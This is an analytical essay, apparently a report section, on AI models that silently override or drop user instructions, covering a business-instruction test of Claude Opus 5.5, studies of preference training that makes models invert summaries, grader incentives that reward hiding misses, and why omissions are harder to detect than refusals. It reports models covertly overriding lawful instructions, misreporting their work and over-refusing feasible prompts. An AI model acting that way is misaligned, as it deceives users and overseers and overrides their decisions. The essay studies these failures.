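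Claude Opus 5.5 was one of two clear outliers, silently overriding the instructions in 62 of the 145 prompts (42.8%). Each prompt was run only once, so chance alone leaves a margin of about eight percentage points either way. If the rate is roughly right, the model often falls short of Anthropic's published wish that Claude not quietly deliver a watered-down version of a task.

One reason for caution is that the result depends heavily on what counts as an override. If the user asks for payment within 90 days and the draft says 60, nobody would dispute that this is an override. If the draft keeps the 90 days but adds "subject to applicable law", readers might disagree about whether the addition weakens the term or is routine drafting. Such additions are common in business documents, so strict and lenient readings of the same responses could produce very different override rates.

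The second is AlShikh's employer. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he is co-founder and chief technology officer of Writer, which sells its own language model to businesses. When Writer released that model, X6, in August 2026, it published a comparison in which X6 had an average score of 0.87 and Claude Opus 4.8 had 0.86. A study that finds a serious fault in a newer Claude model is therefore commercially useful to him. The finding may still be correct, but a researcher without a competing product should repeat the test before anyone relies on the ranking.

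Other evidence neither confirms nor refutes it. *The Instruction Gap* (Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed, 2026) tested 13 models on companies' custom instructions and also found large differences between models. But it measured compliance in general, so its failures include instructions that a model overlooked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model "rarely over-refused benign requests". That could be true of a model that overrides 43% of work orders, because a model that rewrites the payment terms, or quietly changes a source's claims in a summary, hasn't refused anything.

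### Whether a model should change a lawful instruction

One can reasonably argue for letting a model depart from what the user wrote, because people make mistakes in their requests and often care more about the result than their exact words. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) tests agents on requirements that users leave unstated, and treats working them out as part of the job. The best model tested, GPT-5.2 Pro, met all of the unstated requirements in only 48.3% of scenarios. A model that takes every request literally would do badly on such a test and annoy many users.

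But filling a gap is different from replacing something the user specified. The model may sensibly suggest how customers can return the lamp if the shop doesn't mention it, but there is no gap to fill where the shop has written 60 days.

The case for intervening is stronger when an instruction only appears to be lawful. *HireWatch* (2026) tests whether models comply with US employment law under pressure from a company, and it also reports results for people with hiring experience who did the same task. On its measure of legal violations, these people averaged 1.20% when given only a list of job duties and 11.63% when a company policy memo pushed them toward violations. A strong reminder to obey the law lowered the second figure to 1.89%. Employees do go along with bad policies, and a model that objects could protect both the company and its applicants. A silent correction would help less,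 because the manager would never learn that the policy was unlawful and would apply it again at the next interview.

The main argument against changing a lawful instruction is that the user usually has information the model lacks. The shop may have chosen 60 days because its supplier will reimburse refunds for only that long. Two companies may have agreed to harsh-looking payment terms after weeks of negotiation, perhaps in return for a lower price, and a "fairer" draft would reopen the deal. The user also bears the consequences. If the model writes 90 days in the notice, the shop has to honour that period or explain to customers why it won't.

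Two recent tests do not allow models to change a request silently. The scoring rules of *RoleFUZZER* (2026) require models to do what the user asked "and no more". A model that can't complete a required step without inventing something still passes if it stops and tells the user. If a request goes against company policy, the model passes if it refers the user to someone in charge of the policy. *DiscernBench* (2026), which tests agents that receive doubtful requests at work, allows three responses: cooperating, refusing or escalating.

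Flagging the change would settle much of the disagreement. If 60 days seems too short, the model could write the notice with 60 days and add, "You may want to allow longer, because this is a safety problem." The shop then gets the suggestion and still makes the decision. If the model writes 90 days and mentions the change, the shop can still correct the notice, but a manager who skims past the remark will publish the wrong term. AlShikh's standard is safer because it keeps suggestions out of the main draft.

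A note below the text would not settle every case. If the shop wanted to tell customers that the lamp was safe to leave on overnight, the note wouldn't protect anyone who read only the notice, and the model should openly decline to write that sentence. Some prompts also call for the notice and nothing else, so adding a note would break another instruction. And if a model comments on every choice it would have made differently, users will soon learn to ignore its comments.

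None of these objections applies to the lawyer's safety statement. No response can satisfy the prompt, so retrying wouldn't help. Only the shop can decide whether to shorten the statement or raise the limit, and it won't know that it has to unless the model reports the conflict.

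## How training affects whether a model admits a departure

A model that meets more constraints isn't necessarily more likely to disclose the ones it misses. One model might exceed the lamp notice's word limit in half of its notices and tell the shop each time, while another might exceed it in only one notice out of ten but never tell the shop.

The two habits combine as follows:

silent-drop rate = *m* × *s*

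A model's silent-drop rate is *m* × *s*, where *m* is the share of constraints it misses and *s* is the share of those misses that its response doesn't report. A model that misses half its constraints but reports every miss has a rate of 50% × 0%, or 0%, while one that misses 10% and reports none has a rate of 10% × 100%, or 10%. Training can change either *m* or *s* without changing the other, so a developer who measures only *m* won't know whether *s* has changed.

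### Documents the model agrees or disagrees with

The most detailed evidence on this comes from Zahraei and colleagues, who asked models to summarise 940 pairs of documents. The documents average 264 words, and each presents its central claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. Both documents in a pair follow the same template, so if a model reports the claim it agrees with but changes the other, length and style can't explain the difference.

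Of these pairs, 386 concern safety, which here means social bias and false claims about health and science. Another 248 concern facts and mathematics. The remaining 306 cover subjective questions, such as political ones, and act as a control because models hold no firm belief about them.

The main measure is the difference between two rates:

FaithGap = faithful rate when the model agrees − faithful rate when it disagrees

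A model that reports every claim as written has a FaithGap of zero. One that is faithful to 96.7% of the documents it agrees with and 65.5% of the others has a FaithGap of 31.2 percentage points.

A judge model sorted each summary into one of eight behaviours. The examples below are for a document that reports a study "confirming" that 2 + 2 = 5.

| Behaviour | Example |
|---|---|
| Faithful report | "A study confirmed that 2 + 2 = 5." |
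| Open disclaimer | The same sentence, followed by a separate note that the claim contradicts arithmetic. |
| Hedging | "A study claims that 2 + 2 = 5." |
| Editorial label | "A study falsely concluded that 2 + 2 = 5." |
| Appended correction | "A study confirmed that 2 + 2 = 5. However, the answer is 4." |
| Reframing | "In this hypothetical scenario, 2 + 2 = 5." |
| Refusal | "I can't summarise this document." |
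| Silent inversion | "A study confirmed that 2 + 2 = 4." |

Only the first two count as faithful. The other six include refusals and appended corrections, which a reader would notice at once, so the FaithGap measures more than silence. The judge agreed closely with human annotators, with a kappa of 0.952 on whether a summary was faithful and 0.869 on which of the eight behaviours it showed.

When asked directly for a summary, all 22 model versions had a positive FaithGap, from 3.8 to 32.3 points. On the subjective documents, every model's gap was within 5 points of zero. The models could evidently summarise this kind of document, and they departed from a document mainly when it contradicted a firm belief.

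### What preference training changed

Tulu-3's developers published the model at several stages of training, so Zahraei and colleagues could compare the 70-billion-parameter version after it had learned from demonstrations with the same model after preference training. The table gives the results for safety documents that the model disagreed with.

| Behaviour | After demonstrations | After preference training |
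|---|---|---|
| Faithful report | 90.9% | 36.3% |
| Open disclaimer | 0% | 0% |
| Hedging | 2.3% | 4.9% |
| Editorial label | 0% | 7.3% |
| Appended correction | 0.5% | 4.7% |
| Refusal | 0% | 0% |
| Silent inversion | 6.2% | 46.9% |

The share of summaries that silently reversed their source rose from about one in 16 before preference training to nearly half afterwards. In the 8-billion-parameter version, it rose from 10.1% to 37.8%.

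Hedging in this model rose slightly after preference training, and there were no open disclaimers to remove. Editorial labels and appended corrections, which a reader can see, rose from 0.5% to 12.0%. These figures, reported by Zahraei and colleagues, don't support their conclusion that preference training "trains away the hedges and disclaimers" that would have made the change visible.

The share of summaries that were unfaithful (*m*) rose from 9.1% to 63.7%, while the share of those that were silent inversions (*s*) rose only from 68% to 74%. If *s* had stayed at 68%, silent inversions would still have reached about 43% of summaries, so roughly nine-tenths of their increase came from the model departing from its sources more often. Hedging could also count as silent, since the reader can't tell that the summary changed "confirmed" to "claims". By that measure, *s* fell from 93% to 81%.

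Preference training therefore taught this model to change what it reported but not to mention the change. This is just as bad for the reader as losing a habit of disclosure, but the remedy is different. A developer could restore a lost habit by returning to the earlier version of the model. This model's earlier version had no such habit, so the developer would have to teach it.

Tulu-3's last training stage, which rewards answers that a program can confirm, made little difference to the FaithGap, which went from 31.2 to 31.4 points for the larger model and from 26.1 to 23.2 for the smaller one. A program that checks whether a mathematical answer is right gives no reward for a faithful summary of a wrong answer.

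### The proposed cause and the controlled run

Tulu-3's preference training used a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). For a prompt *x*, a preferred response *y*⁺ and a rejected response *y*⁻, the model learns by reducing this loss:

loss = −log σ( β [ log( π(*y*⁺|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁺|*x*) ) − log( π(*y*⁻|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁻|*x*) ) ] )

π is the probability that the model gives a response, and π₀ is the same probability before this stage began. β is a constant that controls how closely the model stays to its starting point, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The formula contains no term for the reason behind the preference. If the rejected response was rude, too long and honest about a missing refund term, training makes all three qualities less likely.

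Zahraei and colleagues propose that the people or models who choose the more "harmless and helpful" response in each preference pair would reject a faithful summary of a harmful claim but treat an unfaithful summary as a minor fault. The model would then learn that repeating a claim it disagrees with is much worse than misreporting a document, and would apply this lesson beyond its training examples.

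They tested the role of safety data by training Llama 3.1 8B themselves with Tulu-3's method, once with all the data and once without the examples that a classifier had marked as relevant to safety. Removing those examples lowered the model's average score on safety tests after preference training from 80.1 to 48.4, but the FaithGap fell only from 21.8 to 20.2 points.

Removing the safety data made summaries of safety documents more faithful, by 2.2 points after the demonstrations and by 7.5 points after preference training. Summaries of documents with factual or mathematical errors became slightly less faithful, which offset part of this improvement in the overall figure. Zahraei and colleagues call safety training "a primary driver" of unfaithfulness on safety topics. In this run, it contributed, but more than nine-tenths of the overall gap remained without the safety data. Preference training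 also added almost as much to the gap without that data (11.5 points) as with it (12.1).

Other preference data may well train the same behavior. People comparing two answers about history or chemistry often prefer the one that corrects a false claim, and a model could learn from this to correct claims in summaries too. The classifier may also have missed some safety examples.

A second intervention had a larger effect. Zahraei and colleagues repeated only the preference stage, using pairs in which the preferred response faithfully summarised a claim the model disagreed with. The FaithGap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. Preference pairs can therefore change this behaviour substantially, although these pairs trained the model on the same task as the test. The result doesn't establish that the original pairs had taught the model to summarise such claims unfaithfully.

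They also sampled 128 summaries of each document from the finished version of OLMo-3 7B, an open model, and measured how likely earlier versions were to produce the same texts. At every stage, the model assigned higher probability to faithful summaries than to unfaithful ones more often than not. For safety documents, this preference dipped at the DPO stage and only partly recovered, while for other documents it hardly dipped. This supports the idea that preference training weakens faithfulness on sensitive topics, but it doesn't separate the effect of the DPO method from that of the data used with it. Zahraei and colleagues acknowledge that another training method might have had the same effect with the same pairs.

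### From summaries to other constraints

All of this evidence comes from tasks in which the model reports what a document says. Applying it to other constraints is an inference, which is stronger for some constraints than for others. A model that treats 60 days as too short for a refund is similar to one that disagrees with a source. But the proposed cause wouldn't explain why a model writes 109 words when the limit is 100, because the model has no belief about the number 100.

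The style of the document also matters. Zahraei and colleagues gave seven models 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation. When asked directly, the models summarised 37.2% to 45.7% of the posts unfaithfully, but silent inversion appeared in only 2 of all 4,592 responses, including those where the model reasoned first. The most common failure was hedging. The posts state their claims less firmly than a formal research summary, and the models seem to have softened those claims instead of reversing them. The 46.9% for Tulu-3, measured with a confident, official-looking source, would therefore be a poor estimate for everyday summaries.

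### How a finished answer can earn more than an honest one

A grader with no bias against honesty can still favour responses that don't mention a missed instruction. Suppose a grader compares two lamp notices that both leave out the 60-day refund term. The first doesn't mention the omission, while the second adds below the notice, "This notice doesn't give the refund term." The grader gives 1 point to any notice that appears complete, a partial mark *v* to one that admits an omission, and 0 to one with an unreported omission that the grader notices.

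If the grader notices a missing term with probability *q*, the silent notice earns 1 − *q* on average. It therefore beats the honest one whenever

1 − *q* > *v*

A hurried grader who catches the gap 30% of the time gives the silent notice an average score of 0.7. If a notice that admits the gap earns 0.5, the model scores higher by leaving out the admission. In preference training, the honest notice would usually be the rejected response, so the model would become less likely to include the admission.

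The developer could correct this by subtracting a penalty, *c*, whenever the grader finds an unreported miss. The silent notice would then score 1 − *q* − *qc* on average. With *q* at 30% and *v* at 0.5, admitting the miss scores higher once *c* is above about 0.67. If the grader finds only 10% of the misses, *c* has to be above 4. Raising *v* would also work, but a model that gets nearly full marks for admitting a miss gains little by including the refund term. Confession training is meant to avoid this by grading the admission separately from the answer.

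Zahraei and colleagues came close to testing this with Tulu-3's reward model, which scores responses during training in place of a person. They used templates to write pairs of faithful and unfaithful responses with the same length and fluency. The reward model scored the faithful response higher in 97.4% of pairs on subjective topics and 78.6% on safety topics, but it favoured the unfaithful response for false factual claims.

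The result was less reassuring for summaries that models had actually written. On safety topics, the unfaithful ones scored slightly higher on average, although the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49). When Zahraei and colleagues scored summaries from successive steps of preference training, the unfaithful ones scored higher at all eight steps for OLMo-3 7B and all ten for Tulu-3 8B. The difference was statistically significant at every OLMo step but only four Tulu steps. The researchers suggest that the real unfaithful summaries were fluent, well-organised corrections, and that the reward model rewarded their quality. They don't claim that it favours unfaithful responses on safety topics.

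These comparisons set faithful responses against unfaithful ones, including open corrections and refusals, so they don't isolate the effect of admitting a miss. A direct test would take copies of one flawed notice, add an admission of the flaw to half of them, and compare the scores. None of the experiments described here does that, so the main support for the claim that graders reward silence over an honest partial answer is the arithmetic above.

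A program that checks constraints can penalise a model for a remark it adds to its answer. Vasileva audited 55,962 failures recorded by 30 of her verifiers and found 5,733 discrepancies. In 3,721 of them, the model had met the constraint in its answer and then added a note that broke it. For example, an essay without the letter "j" failed because it ended with a note saying it contained no "j".

Those notes reported success, but a note about a missed instruction can also lower the score, as it did for the lamp notice. Her answer tags remove the penalty. A developer who used the earlier verifiers as a training reward would have taught the model to stop adding notes.

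### Different models fail in different ways

Two models can be equally unfaithful but differ greatly in how easily users can tell. On the safety documents they disagreed with, Tulu-3 70B after preference training reported 36.3% of claims without change or comment, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported 37.6%. When they failed, Tulu usually inverted the claim silently, whereas Claude usually refused. Google's Gemma-3 27B added an open disclaimer to 24.4% of these summaries, and Zahraei and colleagues count summaries with such disclaimers as faithful. GPT-4o inverted 14.5% and refused only 1.3%.

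Vasileva found a similar contrast with a constraint unrelated to safety, a ban on using a particular letter. She sorted the responses that broke the ban. In some, the model declared the task infeasible and used the letter in its explanation. In most, it attempted the task and used the letter anyway. The rest mainly restated the rule, including the letter itself.

| Model | Failures | Declared the task infeasible | Attempted it and used the letter |
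|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 493 | 443 (90%) | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 431 | 397 (92%) | 34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58 | 50 (86%) | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 204 | 56 (27%) | 144 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 146 | 28 (19%) | 72 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 189 | 1 (1%) | 156 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 628 | 3 (under 1%) | 566 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 511 | 0 | 511 |

The test scores every response in this table as a failure. Across the benchmark, DeepSeek ranks above GPT-5.2, with a whole-prompt rate of 22.4% compared with 18.8%. But when GPT-5.2 broke the letter ban, it usually gave the user a clear sign that something was wrong, and DeepSeek almost never did.

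GPT-5.2 often refused prompts that it could have satisfied, so many of its claims that a prompt was impossible must have been wrong. Even then, a user who reads "this can't be done" can try another model or change the prompt. Vasileva doesn't specify whether the letter failures include her deliberately impossible prompts, for which such a claim would be correct. The last column is only an approximate count of silent drops, because she didn't check whether those responses admitted the mistake elsewhere.

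She attributes the differences to training on when to refuse. That is plausible, since the pattern is much the same across the three GPT models and nearly absent in Llama, but she had no access to the companies' training data. GPT-5.5 is the most encouraging case because it broke the ban far less often than GPT-5.2 and still declared infeasibility in most of its remaining failures. As a result, *m* fell while *s* stayed low.

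Claude's results suggest that a model can disclose one kind of failure and not another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused nearly half of the safety summaries, while Claude 4.6 Opus reported that the task was infeasible in only one of its 189 letter failures. The comparison is loose because these are different models, but training a model to decline harmful requests may do little to make it report that it couldn't follow a spelling rule.

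### Prompts that tell the model always to answer

Companies often try to prevent needless refusals with a line in the system prompt such as "Always answer the question and never say that information is missing." This constraint can conflict with an honest answer, and it makes the model less likely to admit that something is missing. If the lamp shop asks for "our usual refund term" but doesn't provide it, the model has to invent a term, silently leave it out, or disobey the system prompt by saying that the term is missing.

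How often this happens will depend on the model and the exact wording. A related experiment by Zahraei and colleagues shows how banning a remark can backfire. They told models to report only what the document states, without any "knowledge, opinion, or judgment". This helped most of the 15 models they tested, and raised GPT-4o's faithful rate on documents it disagreed with by 17.5 points.

For Gemma-3 12B on social topics, however, the rate fell from 86.9% to 60.6%. The model had often reported a claim and added a separate disclaimer, which the new instruction forbade. The disclaimers disappeared, but many of the new summaries were unfaithful. The larger Gemma-3 27B improved by 11 points on the same topics with the same instruction, so a company can't assume that a prompt tested on one model will work on another, even from the same family.

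Restricting the form of the answer had a smaller effect on average. Across 19 open models, the FaithGap on safety topics averaged 33.0 points when models could only label a claim as supported, contradicted or neither, which left no room for a disclaimer, and 30.6 points when they answered a question in one sentence.

The shop could reduce refusals while still letting the model admit omissions. The instruction "Always return a draft, and list below it anything you couldn't include" requires a usable notice and lets the model report the missing term.

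### What developers ask of their models

Under the version of Anthropic's constitution published in January 2026, Claude should be open about partial help. Whatever a company's system prompt says, Claude should also by default tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look for help elsewhere. An instruction never to refuse wouldn't override that.

OpenAI has a similar rule on partial help in its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Under the 2025 versions, a model should be open when it isn't carrying out all or part of a task, and should not present weak work as its best. It may withhold its reasons.

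Neither document guarantees the behaviour it describes. Claude Sonnet 4.6's behaviour when summarising mostly fit Anthropic's rule, since the model refused far more often than it silently inverted a claim. In AlShikh's test of business instructions, however, Claude Opus 5.5 often silently overrode the instructions.

Both rules also mainly concern deliberate omissions. Losing count of words is accidental, and a model can't admit that its notice is 109 words long unless it first checks the length.

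## Why a silent drop is harder to detect than a refusal

When the model replies "I can't write safety notices", the manager learns of the failure from the reply alone. If the model writes the lamp notice but doesn't report that it is 109 words long, someone else has to find that out. The missing 60-day term also shows up only when someone compares the notice with the prompt.

The person reading the response often can't compare it with the instructions. A customer using a company's chatbot would recognise a refusal at once, but they don't see the system prompt, so they can't know that the company told the model to mention the refund term.

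A refusal also leaves the shop without a notice, so even a manager who never read the reply would find out when there was nothing to post. After a silent drop, the shop has a usable notice, and nobody has an obvious reason to reread the prompt. This difference matters less when no person is waiting for the result. A system that emails the model's output straight to customers could send a refusal as easily as a flawed notice, although the first customers to open the refusal would probably complain.

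To detect a refusal, a checker only has to determine whether the model declined. That check is the same for every prompt, so a company can build one detector and use it everywhere. To detect a silent drop in a prompt with *k* constraints, the checker has to test the response against each constraint, and the next prompt may have different ones.

The manager can also underline the sentence in which the model refuses, but has to read the whole notice to be sure that a refund term is missing. Missing information "leaves no output span to inspect" (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026, *COVERAGE-TRACE*). This applies only to omissions, since the manager could underline the forbidden word "defect" if it appeared in the notice.

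Averages can also hide silent drops. Suppose a model always meets nine of a prompt's ten constraints and never meets the tenth. Its per-constraint rate is 90%, the same as if it missed each constraint one time in ten. Its whole-prompt rate is 0%, which reveals the problem, but only because the tenth constraint applies to every response. If 2% of the shop's notices go overseas and need a different returns address, a model could get that address wrong every time and still have a whole-prompt rate of 98%.

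Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in their test of opposing roles. Among responses that followed one role and dropped the other, 52% followed the first role and 48% the second, which looks even-handed. But when the roles were buyer and seller, 48% of all responses sided with the buyer alone and 14% with the seller alone. A refusal rate can also hide a topic that the model always refuses to discuss, but every user who asks about that topic sees the refusal.

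### A worked example with ten constraints

Suppose a prompt sets ten constraints and the model misses each one 5% of the time. A checker (a person, a program or a judge model) catches 80% of the misses and raises a false alarm on 3% of the constraints the model met. All these events are independent.

The model meets every constraint in 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, of its responses. Each of these gives the checker ten chances to raise a false alarm, so the share of fully compliant responses that it flags is:

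1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%

For any single constraint, the probability of a correct flag is 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04, and the probability of a false one is 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0285. The share of flags that are right is therefore:

0.04 / (0.04 + 0.0285) ≈ 58%

A constraint can go unflagged for two reasons. Either the model met it and the checker agreed (0.95 × 0.97 = 0.9215), or the model missed it and so did the checker (0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01). The probability that a response with no flags still contains at least one miss is:

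1 − (0.9215 / 0.9315)¹⁰ ≈ 10%

For 1,000 responses, the results are as follows.

| | At least one flag | No flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Every constraint met** | 157 | 442 | 599 |
| **At least one constraint missed** | 351 | 50 | 401 |
| **Total** | 508 | 492 | 1,000 |

The checker is useful because 40% of all responses contain a miss, compared with 10% of those that pass the check. But someone has to recheck the half that it flags, and almost a third of those have nothing wrong with them.

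People may also trust the other half too much. *MDEF-AI*, a proposed framework for evaluating AI in clinical decisions, hypothesizes that clinicians treat the absence of an alert as active reassurance, whether or not they know how often the system misses a problem. If the hypothesis is right, a manager who sees no flags will probably post the notice without reading it closely.

Suppose 40% of responses were refusals, so that bad responses were as common as in the example. A refusal detector with the same accuracy would wrongly flag 3% of the good responses instead of 26%, because it makes one check instead of ten. But about 12% of the responses it passed would still be refusals, slightly more than the 10% above. More checks produce more false alarms, but they don't by themselves let more bad responses through. That would happen only if checkers were worse at catching silent drops than refusals.

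### Finding what is absent

There is good evidence that language models are worse at detecting missing text than added text. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines or numbers removed, and asked them to list what was missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed code changes. A short program could do this task perfectly by comparing the two versions.

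They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (the share of listed items that really were missing) and recall (the share of missing items that the model listed):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model can't get a high F1 by copying out the whole poem, because its precision would be low. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning had the best average, 71.2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning scored 69.6%, and GPT-4o scored 42.0%.

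Fu and colleagues then tested three models on the reverse task, in which the models had to find inserted lines. They also repeated the original task with the words "missing line" in each gap. The table gives the F1 scores for poems.

| Model | Finding inserted lines | Finding removed lines | Finding removed lines with the gaps marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 99.5% | 73.5% | 87.4% |
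| Llama 4 Maverick | About 99.5% | 32.8% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | About 99.5% | 30.2% | 50.4% |

They suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each part of a text to the others. A removed line leaves nothing for the model to attend to unless a marker fills the gap. This is plausible, but the marker also shows where to look, which would help any reader. The inserted lines came from a Harry Potter dataset, so they probably stood out in a poem much more than a missing line would. The comparison therefore overstates how much harder it is in general to detect absences than insertions.

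These models are also old by 2026 standards, and some could probably do much better with more reasoning. Newer experiments have used harder and more realistic tasks. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing text and others by deleting it. GPT-5.5 found 71, the most of any system. Eleven systems together found 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. One deletion removed the statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took.

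GPT-5.5 made 512 comments while finding its 71 errors. Litvak didn't check the other comments, many of which may point to real problems in the original papers, so the model's false-alarm rate is unknown. He also gives no separate detection rates for deletions and changes, and a model did most of the matching between comments and errors. The seven undetected deletions suggest that deletions are harder to find, but they don't show by how much.

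*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) gives separate rates for catching wrong entries and restoring missing ones in three older Qwen models. Each model reviewed lists of acceptable answers, some with two wrong entries added and some with two valid entries removed. The models caught 71% to 86% of the wrong entries. The two smaller models restored only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. The largest restored 37.5%, but it also proposed more than five unsupported additions per complete list. Part of the difference comes from the task, since a reviewer has to think of a missing entry rather than judge one already on the list.

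Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough of these tests in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using medical notes based on transcripts of consultations between doctors and patients. They made flawed copies of complete notes by removing, adding or changing one fact. A judge model then scored each note against its transcript. Their main measure is the share of pairs in which the flawed note scored below the complete one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

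Eight versions of the judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or changed facts, but between 0.50 and 0.63 on removed ones. Telling the judge to look for missing information mostly made it flag more notes, including complete ones. One version that gave yes-or-no verdicts flagged 9.6% of notes with a missing fact and 8.9% of complete notes. When its instructions also covered completeness, these rates rose to 40.3% and 31.8%.

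Fox and colleagues, whose company sells evaluation tools, ran these judges without reasoning and with short answers. A Gemini judge did better with one of the same prompts. It flagged 19.9% of notes with a missing fact and 2.1% of complete notes, but it was still much better at finding added or changed facts.

In almost half of the notes with a removed fact, some trace of the fact survived elsewhere. If the lamp notice gave the refund term twice and lost one mention, it would still meet the constraint, so a judge would be right to pass it. But even when the fact was completely gone, the best of the eight versions scored only 0.69, compared with 0.94 for added or changed facts.

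The most helpful change, tested by Fox and colleagues, was to have a model list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one, instead of asking whether anything was missing. This flagged 24.6% of notes with a missing fact and 2.7% of complete notes. A single prompt that told the judge to follow the same procedure, with room to reason, flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Both methods still missed most omissions. If one note in ten lacked an important fact, about 8% of the notes that passed the first method would still lack one.

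Other methods also begin by deciding what to look for. Karkehabadi and colleagues change one chosen fact in the source and measure how far the probability a model assigns to the existing summary falls. It should fall further if the summary includes that fact. In *OmitEHR*, Lin (2026) trained a system on clinicians' past summaries to predict which facts they would include and search for those. A multi-constraint prompt already lists what to look for, which makes the shop's task easier than finding an unspecified gap in a medical note.

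### Whether people notice

People don't seem to have the same difficulty with absences, but they miss many errors of every kind. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages containing planted errors. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and roughly the same share of the factual errors. The messages were short and the readers were trained, so a shop manager wouldn't necessarily do better with a notice.

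Users do report omissions. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' records. When they reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing information more often than invented information. But the comments can't show how many omissions the physicians overlooked. The physicians may also have mentioned omissions more often because the summaries contained more of them.

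Even when someone notices that a fact is missing, they can't always tell whether leaving it out was an error. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found six omissions and one invented fact in 50 AI drafts. Six physicians had also written notes for the same six cases without AI, and 21 of those 36 notes left out the same item as the draft. The physicians may have considered these items unimportant. The invented fact was more clearly an error because it described procedures that nobody had performed, and five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed it.

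Many reports of omissions also turn out to be wrong. *One note in three* (2026), a companion to the paper by Fox and colleagues, used a panel to check possible errors in AI-written notes. The panel confirmed 6.1% of the claimed omissions, compared with 24.6% of the claimed fabrications. A physician on the team reviewed ten of the rejected omissions, confirmed none, and couldn't decide on two. A checker who searches hard for gaps will therefore report many that don't matter or don't exist.

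*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that people miss errors in AI output because it reads fluently, but notes that the studies it identified didn't test this directly. There is better evidence that people defer to an answer they believe comes from an AI system. The review describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggested rating. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

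That experiment tested wrong suggestions, not omissions. None of these studies compares how often people notice a silent drop with how often they notice a refusal. The argument that silent drops are harder to notice is that people detected planted errors at low rates, while a plain refusal is hard to overlook.

### When a refusal is hard to recognise

Plain refusals are also easy for programs to find. The simplest detector searches for set phrases. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) uses a typical list that includes "I cannot", "I don't", "I am sorry" and "an AI language model". Such a list can work well on a narrow task. In *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026), an audit of 4,500 responses found only four false alarms from a list that included terms like "undefined" and "no solution". However, a model assigned most of the labels in that audit, and the researchers have since replaced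 the detector.

Phrase lists make more mistakes on more varied responses. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two automatic methods on responses to XSTest, a set of prompts that tests whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. A phrase search agreed with the consensus labels of three of the paper's researchers on 90.0% of responses, and WildGuard, a model trained to classify responses, agreed on 96.3%.

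Polite wording often causes false alarms. *sudoLLM* (2025) gives the example of a helpful medical answer that begins "I am sorry to hear about the discomfort you are feeling", which a phrase search would count as a refusal. A lamp notice that opened with "I am sorry to tell you" would be miscounted in the same way. In 2024, *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* reported many false alarms from responses that complained about the request and then complied. Its solution was to check for an answer before checking for a refusal.

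A phrase search can also miss refusals, because models word them in many ways. The models in *sudoLLM* were told to refuse with one particular sentence and still produced many variations. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) warns that classifiers trained on general data may not recognise how a particular application refuses, and describes judge models as more flexible. But a judge model may refuse to assess a prompt that sounds harmful, which is why *Think Before Refusal* combined a phrase search with human review.

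Some researchers still prefer phrase searches because they give the same result every time. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compared a phrase search with LlamaGuard-3, a safety classifier, on responses to harmless prompts. The classifier usually found fewer refusals than the phrase search in models that had received further training. It found more in a model that hadn't yet learned to follow instructions (3.2% versus 0.4%), probably because such a model doesn't use the standard phrases.

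The hardest cases are partial refusals. The three people who labelled the XSTest responses disagreed about some of them, including responses that stated a limitation and then offered partial help. To handle such cases, *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) sorts responses into full compliance, partial compliance and noncompliance, judging them by whether they provide what the user requested, not by whether they are helpful in general. This requires comparing the response with the prompt, as detecting a silent drop does.

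In a *safe completion*, the model gives as much help as its safety limits allow instead of refusing outright. This raises the same difficulty. If the response states what was left out, the user can see the gap. If it only gives more general advice than the user requested, the user may mistake that for a complete answer.

*Refusal Steering* (2025) describes how Chinese models evade politically sensitive questions by changing the subject, leaving out information or substituting an official account. A search for refusal phrases would miss these responses. They are silent drops if "refusal" means openly declining, so refusals are easier to detect partly by definition. Counting evasions as refusals would make refusals much harder to detect.

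Some silent drops, however, are very easy to detect. A program can instantly count the 109 words in the original notice and find that it missed the word limit. A hedged refusal can be harder to detect. Suppose the model responds to the lamp prompt with "Safety notices should really come from a qualified professional, but you could start by telling customers to unplug the lamp." People could reasonably disagree about whether this is a refusal.

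### When the claim holds

Whether a silent drop is harder to detect than a refusal depends most on whether the checker has a written list of constraints. Without one, the checker has to decide what the response should have contained, and checkers can disagree about that. Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of various medical details, and the models agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.18). Two models that followed written criteria agreed much more (0.66), although this was a different pair grading different details. The shop has its six requirements in writing, but a user who asks for "a proper recall notice" gives the checker no list to work from.

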